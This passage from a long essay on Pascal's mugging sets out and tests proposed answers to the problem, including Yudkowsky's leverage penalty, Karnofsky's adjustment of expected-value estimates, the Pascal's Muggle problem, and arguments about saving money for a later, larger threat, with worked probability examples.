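A leverage penalty alone does not stop the victim from paying. If she assigns a probability of exactly 1/*N* to the mugger's saving *N* people for five dollars, she expects to save one life for five dollars, which is a bargain. Yudkowsky imagines her haggling. She offers the mugger a penny to save *N*/500 people and gives that a probability of 500/*N*, so she still expects to save one life, now for a penny.

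There is also a problem with the total. A 1/*N* chance of saving *N* people contributes one life to the sum, a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of saving *N* + 1 people contributes another, and so on forever, as in the St Petersburg game. Yudkowsky therefore applies both penalties. A hypothesis that takes *K* bits to describe and involves *N* lives gets a prior of about 2^−*K* / *N*:

expected lives = *N* × 2^−*K* / *N* = 2^−*K*

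The complexity priors add up to at most one, so all the hypotheses together contribute at most one expected life. As long as the victim's utility grows no faster than the number of lives, the sums that diverged in de Blanc's proof now converge.

A prior should describe the world as well as keep sums finite, and Yudkowsky asks what sort of reality would make this prior accurate. The best answer he finds requires a large assumption, that there is a multiverse in which every program runs. Universes with simpler programs get a larger share of reality, and each universe divides its share among everything it contains. He calls what is being divided "magical reality fluid" so that nobody, himself included, mistakes the phrase for an explanation.

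### Threats against one person

Because Hanson's argument counts people, a threatener can get around it by threatening one person with something very bad. If Bostrom's mugger had threatened Pascal with 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) days of misery, *N* would have been one, and the penalty would have had no effect. Yudkowsky answers that figure differently, by giving a random stranger less than one chance in 10^18 of being the master of a simulated world. He thinks a mugger would need a number more like a googolplex, or 10^(10^100), to outweigh the ordinary penalty for complexity. But the mugger could just as easily threaten one person with a googolplex of days of misery.

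The penalty can also apply to threats of long torment if it counts stretches of life instead of people, and in places Yudkowsky does count centuries of life. If the mugger is telling the truth, the victim will spend nearly all of her days in torment, and only about one day in a googolplex will be the day in the alley when she could have prevented it. Before looking around, she should think it extremely improbable that today is that day. The same reasoning applies to a student whose choice of career will affect the next 20,000 days of her life, but her penalty is only about 14 bits, and a glance at a calendar gives her enough evidence to overcome it.

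Intensity of experience is harder to handle. In a later exchange under Yudkowsky's original post, a commenter argued that two people cannot both have power over the same thing, so total power is limited. When someone asked him about a single being who could experience 3^^^3 times as much well-being as everyone else, he conceded that his expected utility would then be undefined.

One could penalize utility itself, giving any claim about *N* units of harm a prior of 1/*N*, whatever the harm consists of. That would block the mugger who threatens "3^^^^3 units of disutility". But the counting argument doesn't support this broader penalty. People who decide many others' fates are rare because few people can decide any one person's fate. Nothing comparable limits how bad a single moment could be.

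### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, became interested in the mugging because of a practical problem. People would recommend a charity because they had multiplied several rough guesses together and arrived at an enormous benefit per dollar. Karnofsky argues in his GiveWell essay *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that such a figure is a measurement subject to error, and that one should combine it with what one already knows.

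He takes an example from a beer-rating site, which treated every beer as if it already had ten reviews at the average of 3.66 stars. A beer with one five-star review scores (5 + 10 × 3.66) / 11, or about 3.8. With a hundred such reviews, it scores about 4.9, because the same claim of excellence counts for more when more evidence supports it.

For estimates that don't come with a number of reviews, Karnofsky uses normal distributions, the familiar bell curves. The adjusted estimate is an average of the prior mean and the claimed value, each weighted by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation). His prior for the value of an action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the unit is the typical spread in the value of one's actions. The mugger claims a value of *x* for paying him, and his claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of *x*:

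adjusted value = (0 × 1 + *x* × 1/*x*²) / (1 + 1/*x*²) = *x* / (1 + *x*²)

| Claimed value | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000 | about 0.001 |

Under the leverage penalty, a larger threat is worth the same as a smaller one, but here it is worth less once the claim passes one unit. Karnofsky welcomes this because he thinks a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100, and much more than a threat to harm 3^^^3. A man who says only that his threat is the greatest his victim will ever face would invite her to assume a large *x*, which weakens his case.

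Karnofsky contrasts this with a fixed discount, which only seems cautious. Someone who is 99.99 per cent sure that the claim is worthless may still value it at 0.0001 × *x*. For a claim of a million units, that is 100 units, while the formula gives one millionth of a unit.

The result depends on how fast the error grows with the claim. If the error's standard deviation stayed at 10, the adjusted value would be *x*/101, and the mugger could raise it without limit by claiming more. If the standard deviation grew as the square root of the claim, the adjusted value would approach 1. The adjusted value eventually falls only if the error grows faster than that. For a stranger's unsupported word, an error as large as the claim seems reasonable.

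The shape of the prior is much more questionable. A normal distribution has very thin tails, so extreme values are almost impossible. An action ten standard deviations above the mean has a prior probability of about one in 10^23, and at a thousand standard deviations the probability is about one in 10^217,150. The prior therefore practically rules out the mugger's claim before he makes it, and it penalizes the claim far more severely than a leverage penalty would.

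Adding even a one-in-a-billion prior chance that paying is worth *x*, whatever *x* is, is enough to make the mugging work again. On Karnofsky's error model, a claim of *x* is about 1.65 times as probable if the value is *x* as it is if the value is near zero, so the claim raises that chance to about 1.65 in a billion. If *x* is a trillion, this adds about 1,650 units to the adjusted value, which would otherwise be one trillionth.

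The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-founded the charity Giving What We Can, commented under the post that he agreed with adjusting estimates using a prior, but that a normal or log-normal prior (one that is normal on a logarithmic scale) was wrong for the mugger's case. He didn't explain why. Karnofsky had said that his prior came from life experience. A lifetime of ordinary decisions shows how much such decisions matter, but it gives much less information about whether anyone has powers from outside the world, which is what the tail of the distribution represents. Karnofsky had more confidence in his intuitions than in his model.

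### Pascal's Muggle

A prior small enough to justify refusing the mugger may also be too small for any evidence to overcome. Yudkowsky names this problem after the Muggles in the Harry Potter books, people without magic who don't notice the magic around them. In his dialogue, the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives instead of threatening them, but the arithmetic is the same.

The Muggle refuses because he thinks the chance that he could affect so many people is about one in a googolplex. The mugger's clothes then turn into robes filled with galaxies, and a fiery gap opens in the sky. The Muggle admits that the man probably does run the universe as a simulation, but he still feels certain that the man is lying about the googolplex of lives and says that nothing could change his mind.

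He is right about the numbers. Yudkowsky assumes a person receives one megabit of sensory data per second for a century, with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit. That is about 3 × 10^15 bits, each contributing a factor of at most a trillion, so the largest possible likelihood ratio is roughly 10^(4 × 10^16). Yudkowsky's own ceiling is far higher, at 10^(10^26), but even that would barely change odds of one to a googolplex. Long before the evidence became strong enough, it would be more probable that the Muggle's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced the whole experience.

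A few days later, a colleague shows the Muggle some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The Muggle calculates that, if the equations were true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. People alive today would then have leverage over a googolplex of lives, because they could prevent those lives by destroying themselves. The Muggle concludes that the equations must be wrong.

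The second scene is more damaging than the first. No display in the sky could show that a mugger's number is a googolplex rather than half that, so a victim can reasonably believe in his powers but doubt his number. In the laboratory scene, the number follows from well-tested physics, and the Muggle rejects the physics because of what it would allow people to do.

### Yudkowsky's answers

Yudkowsky thinks the problem disappears in a universe of the size we seem to live in. He supposes that the reachable galaxies could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that this future depends on the roughly 10^11 humans who have ever lived. Allowing for ten decisive occasions, the prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10^11 × 10 / 10^80, or 10^−68. Overcoming that prior takes only 226 bits of evidence, and the eyes alone supply about a megabit per second. The experiences just have to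 be as rare in the universe as the position one claims to occupy.

With a number like 3^^^3, no experience could be rare enough to convince the victim. But Yudkowsky noticed that evidence can still change what she does. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times as probable if the mugger is honest as if he is lying. By Bayes' rule, her probability that he is honest rises from 1/3^^^3 to a billion times that. Multiplying by 3^^^3 lives gives an expected billion lives, so she hands over the five dollars. If he had said 3^^^4, she would have started from 1/3^^^4 and reached the same total. Her decision therefore depends on the evidence and not on the size of the threat, as one would want.

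The mugger in this dialogue also makes a rank claim, telling her that "you're never going to top that", but only after he has the money. Making the claim earlier would have made no difference, because the size of the number cancels out.

Yudkowsky found this answer a little too clever, because the victim pays while almost certain that paying achieves nothing. He writes that if he saw the hole in the sky, he would reconsider everything, including the prior. If he had given a hypothesis odds of one to a quadrillion and then saw evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of a billion, Bayes' rule would put the new odds at one to a million. He would instead conclude that his original odds had been wrong.

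A false hypothesis has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of ever receiving evidence that favours it by a billion to one. People miscalculate priors far more often than that, so when such evidence appears, a miscalculated prior is the better explanation.

### The argument from hypothetical updates

Yudkowsky's mugger immediately takes advantage of this concession. If the hole in the sky would make the victim take him seriously, he argues, she must already give him a fair chance. Bayes' rule works backwards as well as forwards:

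prior odds = posterior odds / likelihood ratio

Suppose that seeing a hole open in the sky would bring her to even odds on the claim. The likelihood ratio of that evidence can't exceed 10^(10^26), so her odds before seeing it must be at least 1 to 10^(10^26). Even at those odds, the expected number of lives at stake out of 3^^^3 is unimaginably large, so she should pay now, without waiting for the evidence.

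In a longer version of the argument, the victim goes through a portal and has days of adventures in which everything the mugger said appears to come true. She must then decide whether his story is true or she is hallucinating. Suppose the adventures last a week and she takes in a megabit of experience per second. The chance that a random hallucination would produce exactly those experiences is about one in 10^(1.8 × 10^11). If she would still find the mugger's story more probable, her prior for it must have been greater than that chance multiplied by her prior for hallucinating. This lower bound is tiny, but vastly larger than one in a googolplex.

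Yudkowsky accepts that his position is incoherent but thinks this is excusable in someone with limited computing power. He compares it to the position of a person who gives a theorem a probability of 50 per cent, then sees a lemma that makes the proof obvious and raises the probability to 91 per cent. Her axioms already implied the theorem, but she couldn't have known that until someone showed her the lemma. In the same way, the mugger has to produce his evidence, and asking his target to imagine it is not enough.

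This reply defends a fallible person better than it defends the prior. If the victim knows now that she would abandon the penalty on seeing a certain kind of evidence, she already has some reason to doubt it. Her position is stronger if she says that the adventure would convince her of the mugger's powers but not of the number he claims, since nobody could count a googolplex of people in a week. The argument then sets a lower limit on the probability that he is a wizard, but not on the probability that the number is true.

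The mugger also appeals to human error, asking whether anyone could make 3^^^3 statements with that much confidence and be wrong only about once. Yudkowsky admits that he couldn't. But if he raised the probability of every such statement to allow for his mistakes, the probabilities of incompatible statements would add up to more than one. Similarly, it isn't overconfident to give each of a trillion lottery tickets a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning.

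### In defence of dogmatic priors

Critics call priors of this kind dogmatic, and some later defenders have accepted the label. They point out that all learning from experience depends on a prior that experience can't justify. If every sequence of 100 coin tosses is equally probable at the start, then after 99 heads in a row two sequences are still possible, one ending in heads and one in tails, so the chance of another head is one half. Expecting heads requires favouring simple patterns from the beginning, and defending that preference by its past success assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

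People accept Occam's razor anyway, because they can't manage without it. Defenders of a prior that penalizes enormous stakes argue that it is justified in the same way, since without it every decision depends on wild possibilities. The prior still allows sensible long shots. For example, a voter with a one-in-*N* chance of deciding an election that affects *N* people may have a good reason to vote. The prior only blocks arguments that rely entirely on "you can't rule it out" and the size of the stakes.

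The obvious objection is that this reasoning is backwards. People should form beliefs by looking at the world and then decide what to do, but the defenders adjust their beliefs to avoid a decision they dislike. They can reply with Savage's account of probability, in which thinking rain more probable than snow is the same as preferring to bet on rain. On that account, a probability close to zero describes how someone is prepared to act, and she has no separate belief to distort.

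Usefulness is also a weak reason for choosing one particular prior. A prior that favoured simplicity everywhere except for one pet theory would let people learn almost as well as Occam's razor does. The comparison with Occam's razor is also inexact, because nobody has found a way to predict the next toss without some assumption about patterns, while a victim can resist the mugger without changing her beliefs, for instance by bounding her utilities.

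Even a successful defence would work only when the victim has to estimate the probability herself. If a source she had every reason to trust told her that there was exactly one chance in 10^30 of saving 10^40 people, her prior would no longer give her a reason to refuse. She would have to pay, or change her utilities or the rule that combines them with probabilities.

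## The 2010s: holding out for a larger threat, and the claim that none will come

So far, the victim has weighed the mugger's threat only against the loss of five dollars. But if those are her last five dollars, handing them over also leaves her with nothing to give the next person who threatens her. Contributors to internet forums gave this as a reason to refuse, and a mugger who wants to answer it has to address future threats.

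### The last five dollars

A contributor to *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that anyone who takes tiny chances of enormous utilities seriously can't consider only the offer in front of her. If a mugger offers her 3^^^3 units of utility for five dollars, she might be able to talk him into offering more. Another mugger "just around the corner" might give her 4^^^4 units for her last five dollars. The contributor thought de Blanc's proof had described basically this explosion of possibilities. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had earlier put the idea more briefly, suspecting that a dollar already has infinite expected value: "Maybe the next mugger will make even bigger threats."

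The same reasoning works with small numbers. Suppose a man threatens a thousand deaths on Monday, and there is a one-in-five chance that an equally credible man will threaten ten thousand on Tuesday. Before allowing for credibility, keeping the money for Tuesday prevents an expected 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000 deaths, while spending it on Monday prevents 1,000. She should therefore keep it, even though the second man will probably not appear.

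Later threats may also come with better evidence. In another forum thread, a commenter imagined a victim who has already paid one mugger when a second arrives. The second mugger notices her doubt and makes large glowing text appear in front of her, which says that he really does have powers from outside the Matrix. This gives her a reason to pay him, but she has no money left.

Someone else argued that even if the victim meets a genuine mugger in her lifetime, she will meet many more frauds, and if she gives everything to the first mugger without checking, she will have nothing left to pay the genuine one. If one mugger in a thousand is genuine, paying the first gives her a one in a thousand chance of paying the right man. Waiting for the glowing text is certain to work if only the genuine mugger can produce it, but waiting gains her nothing if he looks and sounds just like the frauds.

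The argument therefore depends on genuine threateners proving themselves, and its author thought they had good reason to. To illustrate, he demanded 100 dollars for a civil liberties charity, threatened to blow up the sun, and asked whether blowing up the moon as a warning shot would make a difference. His opponent refused to pay but admitted that blowing up the moon would change his mind. The opponent still wanted to know what to do about a single mugging with no others to follow, and he wouldn't trust a decision procedure that failed there, however well it did elsewhere. The author answered that real situations are much more like the repeated case, which is also easier to solve. Both men seem right. Investigating before paying is good advice, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the calculation when there is nothing left to investigate.

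A commenter under Yudkowsky's post had given a more mundane example of a limited budget. You have a twenty-dollar bill, and two muggers demand ten dollars each. One has a homemade pistol with a single shot. The other seems to be unarmed, but a friend of his, rumoured to be a professional sniper, is said to be watching. If you pay both, you can't afford the bus and have to walk home through a bad part of town, where a third mugger may be waiting. The commenter argued that societies which spent too much on warding off unlikely disasters, such as divine wrath, fell to famine or to their neighbours.

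The reply was that keeping five dollars in case another mugger comes is hardly disagreeing with Pascal's mugging, since it means "steering our life around" it. This is fair, because someone who refuses a mugger in case a worse one comes has accepted the mugger's way of calculating and applied it to possible future muggers as well.

### Mugging the same person twice

Someone who pays once can also expect to pay again. A contributor to *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* observed that a mugger who gets five dollars from her can come back for another five, or make a larger threat and ask for ten. At a fixed probability of one in a trillion, a threat worth 10 trillion dollars justifies paying up to ten dollars. To get a house worth 300,000 dollars, the mugger needs a threat worth 3 × 10^17 dollars, which he can make by adding a few zeros. The contributor saw nothing to stop the demands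 from growing to a year of slavery, or a lifetime as the mugger's mind-controlled puppet. He thought it plainly wrong to become a puppet for anyone who could write down a big enough number, and concluded that it must be wrong to hand over the five dollars too.

Another contributor asked whether the first could calculate that giving in to all those muggers would be worse than refusing one who was telling the truth. Losing a house would be far less bad, and so would launching missiles that kill billions, because any conceivable probability times 3^^^^3 lives is a far larger loss. The first contributor had a better answer than his examples suggested. People who give in to everyone may be unable to give in to a mugger who means it, because earlier muggers have taken their last five dollars or made them promise to ignore the next one. That loss is as large as the threat itself. Refusing should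 also make further muggings less likely, if muggers want the money.

He argued that anyone willing to pay a Pascal's mugger would run out of money long before meeting one. Imagine that "PMUG" is a common abbreviation for a Pascal's mugging, and that someone receives a four-letter message so garbled that it could have been anything. There are 26^4, or 456,976, possible messages, so the chance that it was a mugging is one in 456,976. Dividing 3^^^^3 lives by less than half a million makes no practical difference, so anyone who would pay the original mugger should also send this stranger five dollars. If a colleague says hello, there may be one chance in a googol (10^100) that the greeting was a misheard threat, so the colleague should be paid too.

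The contributor would probably give in, however, if the threat were unique, like a meteor, or if the mugger appeared out of thin air, unlike all previous muggers. In either case, he would no longer expect the threat to be repeated or more important decisions to follow. A mugger whose victim is saving her money therefore has an interest in persuading her that his threat is one of these exceptions.

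### Why a larger number may not help

The mugger could instead try his usual method and name a larger number. A participant in a later forum discussion thought this would always work. He said you can calculate the expected value of keeping your money for a real wizard you might meet next year, and the mugger can beat whatever figure you get. His opponent replied that the value of keeping the money also rises with the mugger's claim, because if anyone can break the laws of physics on that scale, there are probably better ways to benefit from it than giving this man a wallet.

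They were making different assumptions about the future. If the victim thinks that keeping her money would save an expected 100 lives, whatever the mugger says, he can outweigh this with a large enough threat. If she gives him one chance in a trillion of carrying it out, he needs to threaten more than 100 trillion people. But suppose she thinks there is one chance in five that a later mugger, equally credible, will threaten ten times as many people as this one does. Keeping the money is then worth twice as much as paying, however many people he threatens. Raising his threat from a million deaths to a trillion makes both paying and waiting a million times more valuable.

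He has to change her estimate of one in five, and he tries to do so by telling her, "This is the greatest threat you will ever face." If she believes him, she has no larger threat to save for.

The forum arguments come close to this reply. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Wei Dai asked what would happen if the mugger added that he was the only person with that kind of power, although he meant this as a problem for Hanson's counting argument. The commenter who threatened the sun said that a mugger must persuade his victim that no similarly credible muggers exist. Ordinary muggers do this by brandishing a weapon, which makes them more credible than other muggers. Claiming to be the greatest threat the victim will ever face serves the same purpose as the weapon, but anyone can make that claim.

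The claim that no larger threat will come also has to cover more than threats from rivals. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one person worried about the next mugger, but another thought it much more likely that the same mugger "will return with higher blackmail demands". Even the only wizard in the world could make a larger threat next week, and people with no powers can name any number they like.

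### How far to believe the forecast

The victim can treat the rank claim like any other testimony. In an invented example, she expects to hear 20 comparable threats in her life, in random order, and the mugger's is the fifth and the largest so far. The largest of all 20 is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance that it is among the first five is 5/20. If it is, it must be the mugger's, because his is the largest of those five. Before he says anything about its rank, his threat therefore has a 25 per cent chance of being the greatest she will ever face.

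Suppose that people whose threat really is the greatest say so 90 per cent of the time, and that everyone else says so 80 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125:

posterior odds = (1 : 3) × 1.125 = 1.125 : 3

That is a probability of about 27 per cent. His announcement has moved her by two percentage points.

Even a ratio of 1.125 may be too high. The claim carries information only if what this man says now is connected to the threats she will hear in later years, and he can't see her future. He does know how large his own threat is, and larger threats are more likely to be the greatest, but if he has told her the number, she knows that too.

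She can learn much more from the number he names than from his boast. If 15 more threats are coming and each has a 10 per cent chance of being larger than his, the chance that none will be is 0.9^15, or about 21 per cent. If each has only a 1 per cent chance of being larger, it is 0.99^15, or 86 per cent. A mugger can therefore make it very probable that his threat is the greatest she will ever face by naming a number that hardly anyone would think of. Naming it doesn't make him any more able to hurt people, and even a child who threatens 3^^^^3 deaths may well be making the greatest threat his sister will ever hear.

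The assumption that threats come in random order is also questionable when they have been growing. If each is larger than the one before, every threat is the greatest so far, and only the last can be the greatest of all. Claiming that a threat is the greatest one will ever face then implies that no more will follow.

Past escalation counts against that promise. Five threats in random order have only one chance in 120 of arriving from smallest to largest (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders), while steady escalation would certainly produce that order. If the victim at first gave steady escalation a 10 per cent chance, her odds on it rise from 1:9 to 120:9, or about 93 per cent. If the threats are steadily escalating, the fifth of 20 can't be the greatest. The rank claim can therefore be true only if the order is random, which now has a 7 per cent chance, and even then the claim has only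 a 25 per cent chance of being true. Its probability drops from 25 per cent to under 2 per cent. With the same likelihood ratio as before, the mugger's assurance raises it to about 2 per cent. If he has already made the same claim about each of his earlier threats, she has even more reason to ignore it.

### When it is better to wait

To decide what to do with the money, she has to compare the threats' credibility as well as their size. Suppose, in another example, that the first mugger threatens a million deaths, and she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that he will carry out the threat if she refuses and no chance if she pays. Paying him therefore averts one expected death. Each new threat, if there is one, is ten times larger than the one before it and half as credible. Let *q* be the probability that the current threat is the last.

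If she waits for the next threat and pays then, she averts:

(1 − *q*) × 10 × ½ = 5 × (1 − *q*) expected deaths

This is more than one whenever *q* is below 0.8. The five dollars are gone either way, so their value doesn't affect the comparison. She does better by holding out for one more round unless she is at least 80 per cent confident that no further threat is coming.

The numbers grow at every round, but the ratio between one threat and the next stays the same. If *q* is still below 0.8 when the second threat arrives, the same calculation tells her to wait for the third. With *q* at one half throughout, her plans compare as follows:

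| When she plans to pay | Chance that the threat arrives | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| At the first threat | 1 | 1 |
| At the second | 1 in 2 | 2.5 |
| At the third | 1 in 4 | 6.25 |
| At the tenth | 1 in 512 | about 3,815 |
| Never | none | 0 |

Any plan to pay at a later threat is better than any plan to pay at an earlier one. But a woman who always waits for a later threat never pays and averts nothing, which is worse than any plan in the table that ends with her paying.

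The total expected harm in this example, counting every threat that might ever come, is 1 + 2.5 + 6.25 and so on, another sum that doesn't converge. The table avoids this problem by counting only the deaths that her five dollars would avert. The sum diverges whenever 5 × (1 − *q*) is at least 1, and waiting is the better choice whenever that product is greater than 1, so the total is infinite whenever waiting is better.

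Here the rank claim can change whether she should pay. Because the threats keep growing, "greatest" means "last", so if she believes the mugger, *q* goes up. Starting from one half, a likelihood ratio of 1.125 raises *q* only to 0.53, and she keeps waiting. Raising *q* from one half to above 0.8 would take a ratio of more than 4. Muggers whose threat is the last would have to make the claim more than four times as often as other muggers, which isn't plausible when any mugger can make it so easily. But if she already put *q* at 0.79, a ratio of 1.125 raises it to 0.81, and she should pay instead of waiting.

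Even then, he has only persuaded her that there is nothing better to save her money for. If *q* were 1, she would be back in the original mugging, comparing five dollars with a tiny chance of a vast harm. Someone who would have refused a lone mugger, because she bounds her utilities or for any other reason, can accept the rank claim and still keep her money.

### Choices with no best option

Philosophers had studied this kind of decision long before the forum discussions. John Pollock's *How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?* (1983) describes a bottle of EverBetter wine, which improves forever. On any given day, its immortal owner would do better to wait another day before opening it, but if he always waits, he never drinks it.

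In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne describe a man in Purgatory to whom God offers two days in Heaven later in return for one day in Hell now. He accepts, and each evening God offers him the same trade again. Each trade is good, since Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, but by accepting them all he spends eternity in Hell. The three philosophers argue that a person who can bind himself to a plan should choose one that ends the trading. Someone who cannot bind himself may end up with the worst outcome without making a mistake in any single choice.

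*The Number Choosing Game*, a January 2016 post on the forum LessWrong, removes time from the problem. A player names any number and receives that much utility. She could always have named a larger number, so no choice is best, and the post argues from this that perfect rationality can't exist.

A victim who holds out for larger threats is in much the same position as the owner of the wine. She can avoid waiting forever by deciding in advance to pay at, say, the tenth threat and keeping to it. Ten is arbitrary, and eleven would be better, but either beats never paying. Unlike the wine's owner, who can be sure that tomorrow's wine will be there, the victim may never hear the next threat. Her expected gain rises only because the threats grow faster than her chance of hearing them shrinks.

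Human lives are finite, so a real person does have a best plan. If she can hear at most 20 threats, that plan is to pay at the twentieth. In the example above, this averts about 36 million expected deaths, compared with one if she pays at once. But her chance of ever hearing a twentieth threat is one in 524,288, so she will almost certainly refuse every mugger she meets while waiting for one who never comes. This isn't much of an escape from Pascal's mugging, because a tiny chance of an enormous harm still determines what she does with her money.

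### What makes a later threat worth saving for

So far, each threat has been half as credible as the one before. More generally, waiting one round is better if:

(1 − *q*) × (growth in size) × (change in credibility) > 1

| The next threat, compared with this one | Its relative weight | Wait if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger, half as credible | 5 | 0.8 |
| 10 times larger, a fifth as credible | 2 | 0.5 |
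| 10 times larger, a tenth as credible | 1 | never |
| 10 times larger, a twentieth as credible | 0.5 | never |
| Same size, 1,000 times as credible | 1,000 | 0.999 |

If a threat's credibility falls as fast as its size grows, as it does under a leverage penalty, then the next threat has exactly the same expected harm as this one. Since it might never arrive, waiting for it is worse than acting now. The claim that no larger threat will come makes no difference to the decision, because a larger threat wouldn't have been worth waiting for anyway.

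Doubts that grow more slowly may still justify refusing every offer, without making the larger offers less attractive. Bostrom's Pascal gave the promise of 100 livres a one in 1,000 chance of being kept. For the promise of 20,000 livres to be worth less to him, he would have had to give it a chance below one in 200,000. If he gave it a chance between one in 200,000 and one in 2,000, both offers would be bad deals at a price of 10 livres, but the larger would be the better one.

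The last row of the table describes the mugger with the glowing text. His threat is no larger than the first man's, but the victim has a thousand times as much reason to believe it. If there is more than one chance in a thousand that such a man will come, she should keep her money for him. A rank claim about the number of deaths does not rule him out.

A victim may know that the rank claim is true and still have good reason to keep her money. Suppose the mugger threatens a million deaths, the most anyone will ever threaten her with, and she thinks there is one chance in a trillion that he will kill them if she doesn't pay. Paying him averts 0.000001 expected deaths. Next week, a man with a gun may demand five dollars from her, with a 10 per cent chance of killing someone if she can't pay. If she thinks there is even one chance in a thousand that she will meet him, keeping the money averts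 0.0001 expected deaths, a hundred times as many.

To remove her reason to wait, the mugger would have to show that no later use of the five dollars will be worth more, taking both size and credibility into account. This includes uses unrelated to threats, such as a bus fare or a donation. The participant in the later discussion who thought a large enough number would always win eventually changed the thought experiment so that the victim's money was good only in a shop selling fancy cars and clothes. With nothing important left to save the money for, a vast threat again seems to outweigh whatever she could buy. His opponent answered that so many unrealistic assumptions made the case a misleading guide to real decisions, but he conceded that under them she should probably pay.

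### "No greater threat is conceivable"

If the person being threatened knew that this was the greatest threat she would ever face, she wouldn't need to guess who else might come. But when utility is unbounded, no finite harm can make that claim true, because she can always imagine a threat with one more victim.

He might mean only that nobody can picture anything worse. That may be true, since nobody can picture 3^^^^3 deaths either, but she can still describe a worse threat by adding one more death. Or he might mean that he has reached the limit of his own powers, but that tells her nothing about anyone else's. Neither reading gives her a reason to give him her last five dollars.

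A cleverer mugger could avoid numbers altogether. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post proposed a threat whose harm is twice the disutility of losing five dollars, divided by the probability that the threat is true. If that probability is *p* and we measure harm in dollars, the expected harm is:

*p* × (10 / *p*) = 10 dollars

This is always more than the five dollars he asks for, however small *p* is. It seems to guarantee that the threat is large enough.

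Whether the mugger has specified a harm depends on how probable she thinks harms of different sizes are. Suppose she starts with *p* at one in a million, which makes the harm 10 million dollars. She may think a stranger has only one chance in a billion of doing that much damage. Then *p* is one in a billion, which makes the harm 10 billion dollars, and she finds that even less probable. If her probability for a harm of *H* dollars is always below 10/*H*, no value of *p* fits, and the threat has no definite size. If some value does fit, the corresponding harm already had an expected cost to her of ten dollars, and the mugger could have named it directly.

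A mugger who threatens endless suffering avoids the reply that one more victim could always be added, because no finite number of extra victims can make a finite threat as bad as one that never stops. A contributor to *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* thought such a threat might be no less probable than a threat to kill 3^^^^3 people. Someone who shuts a person in a box and makes them feel the death of one stranger after another has to keep count to stop at 3^^^^3, but doesn't need to count if he never means to stop.

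The contributor then tried to work out whether she should hand over the five dollars and reached two opposite answers. The first was that she should keep the money, because a later mugger might threaten endless harm, which would be infinitely worse than anything this one had threatened. The second was that she should pay now, because a mugger intending endless harm might come when this one had left her too disabled to deal with him. The contributor admitted that this reasoning didn't seem to lead to a conclusion.

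An endless harm turns the problem back into one about infinite value, like Pascal's original wager. If every year of the harm is equally bad, paying and refusing both have an expected utility of minus infinity, as long as each leaves some chance of it. She could instead choose the act that makes endless harm less likely, but then the finite threats would stop mattering, including the one for 3^^^^3 lives, and her choice would depend only on which of two tiny probabilities was smaller. She can't learn which is smaller from the mugger's promise that no one will ever make a greater threat.

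Even endless suffering isn't clearly the greatest conceivable threat, because two people suffering forever seems worse than one. If her scale has only one infinite value, both cases get the same score, and the limit claim is true only in the sense that nothing scores worse.

### From the rank of a threat to its truth

Suppose the victim somehow knew for certain that she would never hear a greater threat. This could make the mugger's threat more credible in one way. If he is telling the truth and she is among the people he will kill, she won't live to hear another threat, so his is bound to be the greatest. If he is bluffing, she goes on living, and on the earlier figures his threat has a 25 per cent chance of being the greatest. Learning that it is the greatest would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 4. If her prior odds that he would carry out the threat on her refusal were 1 to 1,000,000,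 they would rise to 1 to 250,000.

But she has only his word for it. Assume again that muggers make the rank claim 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 80 per cent of the time when it is false. A mugger who will really kill her makes it with probability 0.9. A bluffer makes it with probability:

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.825

The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.825, or about 1.09, which raises the odds from 1 in 1,000,000 to roughly 1 in 917,000. If the harm wouldn't kill her or otherwise end later threats, this effect disappears. If bluffers use superlatives more often than people who mean what they say, the ratio falls below 1 and the claim makes the harm less likely.

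A ratio of 1.09 raises the expected harm by about 9 per cent, whether the mugger threatens to kill ten people or 3^^^^3, so it changes her decision only if she was already within about 9 per cent of paying. A contributor to *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* argued similarly about muggings in general that a shift in probability of one in a googolplex can dominate a decision only if the possibilities on each side were already balanced to within one in a googolplex.

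The claim that this is the greatest threat the victim will ever face therefore mainly affects what she gives up by paying now. If she believes it, she can stop saving her money for larger threats. She still has to decide whether this threat is worth five dollars, and the claim barely changes the probability that the harm is real.

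## 2014 to 2023: when the size of a threat counts against it

Any mugger can say that his is the greatest threat his victim will ever face, so she learns little from hearing it. She may learn more from the number he names, because he chose it and she can ask why. In 2007 Hanson suggested assuming that vast harms have a low correlation with "what any random person claims to be able to effect". His counting argument is about how few people could have such power. Other replies focus on the act of making the threat, which they treat as testimony from someone who wants money.

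### Naming a probability first

Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares Bostrom's mugging to a game in which two players name numbers in turn, and the second wins if his is higher. Few people would agree to go first. In another version, the second player wins if *m* × 1/*n* is greater than 1, where *n* is the first player's number and *m* is the second's. This is the same game, because the product exceeds 1 exactly when *m* is greater than *n*.

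Bostrom's Pascal loses because he commits to a probability before hearing the offer. Baumann ends with a joke in the mugger's style, a promise to return tomorrow with much more money in the wallet.

The obvious remedy is to make the mugger name the harm before the victim assigns a probability. *Pascal's mugging and the order of quantification*, a forum post, puts this in logical terms. The mugger argues that, whatever the probability, he can name a harm large enough to outweigh it, but the victim's probability depends on the harm he names. If that probability falls fast enough as the harm grows, which it does under a leverage penalty, no harm is large enough.

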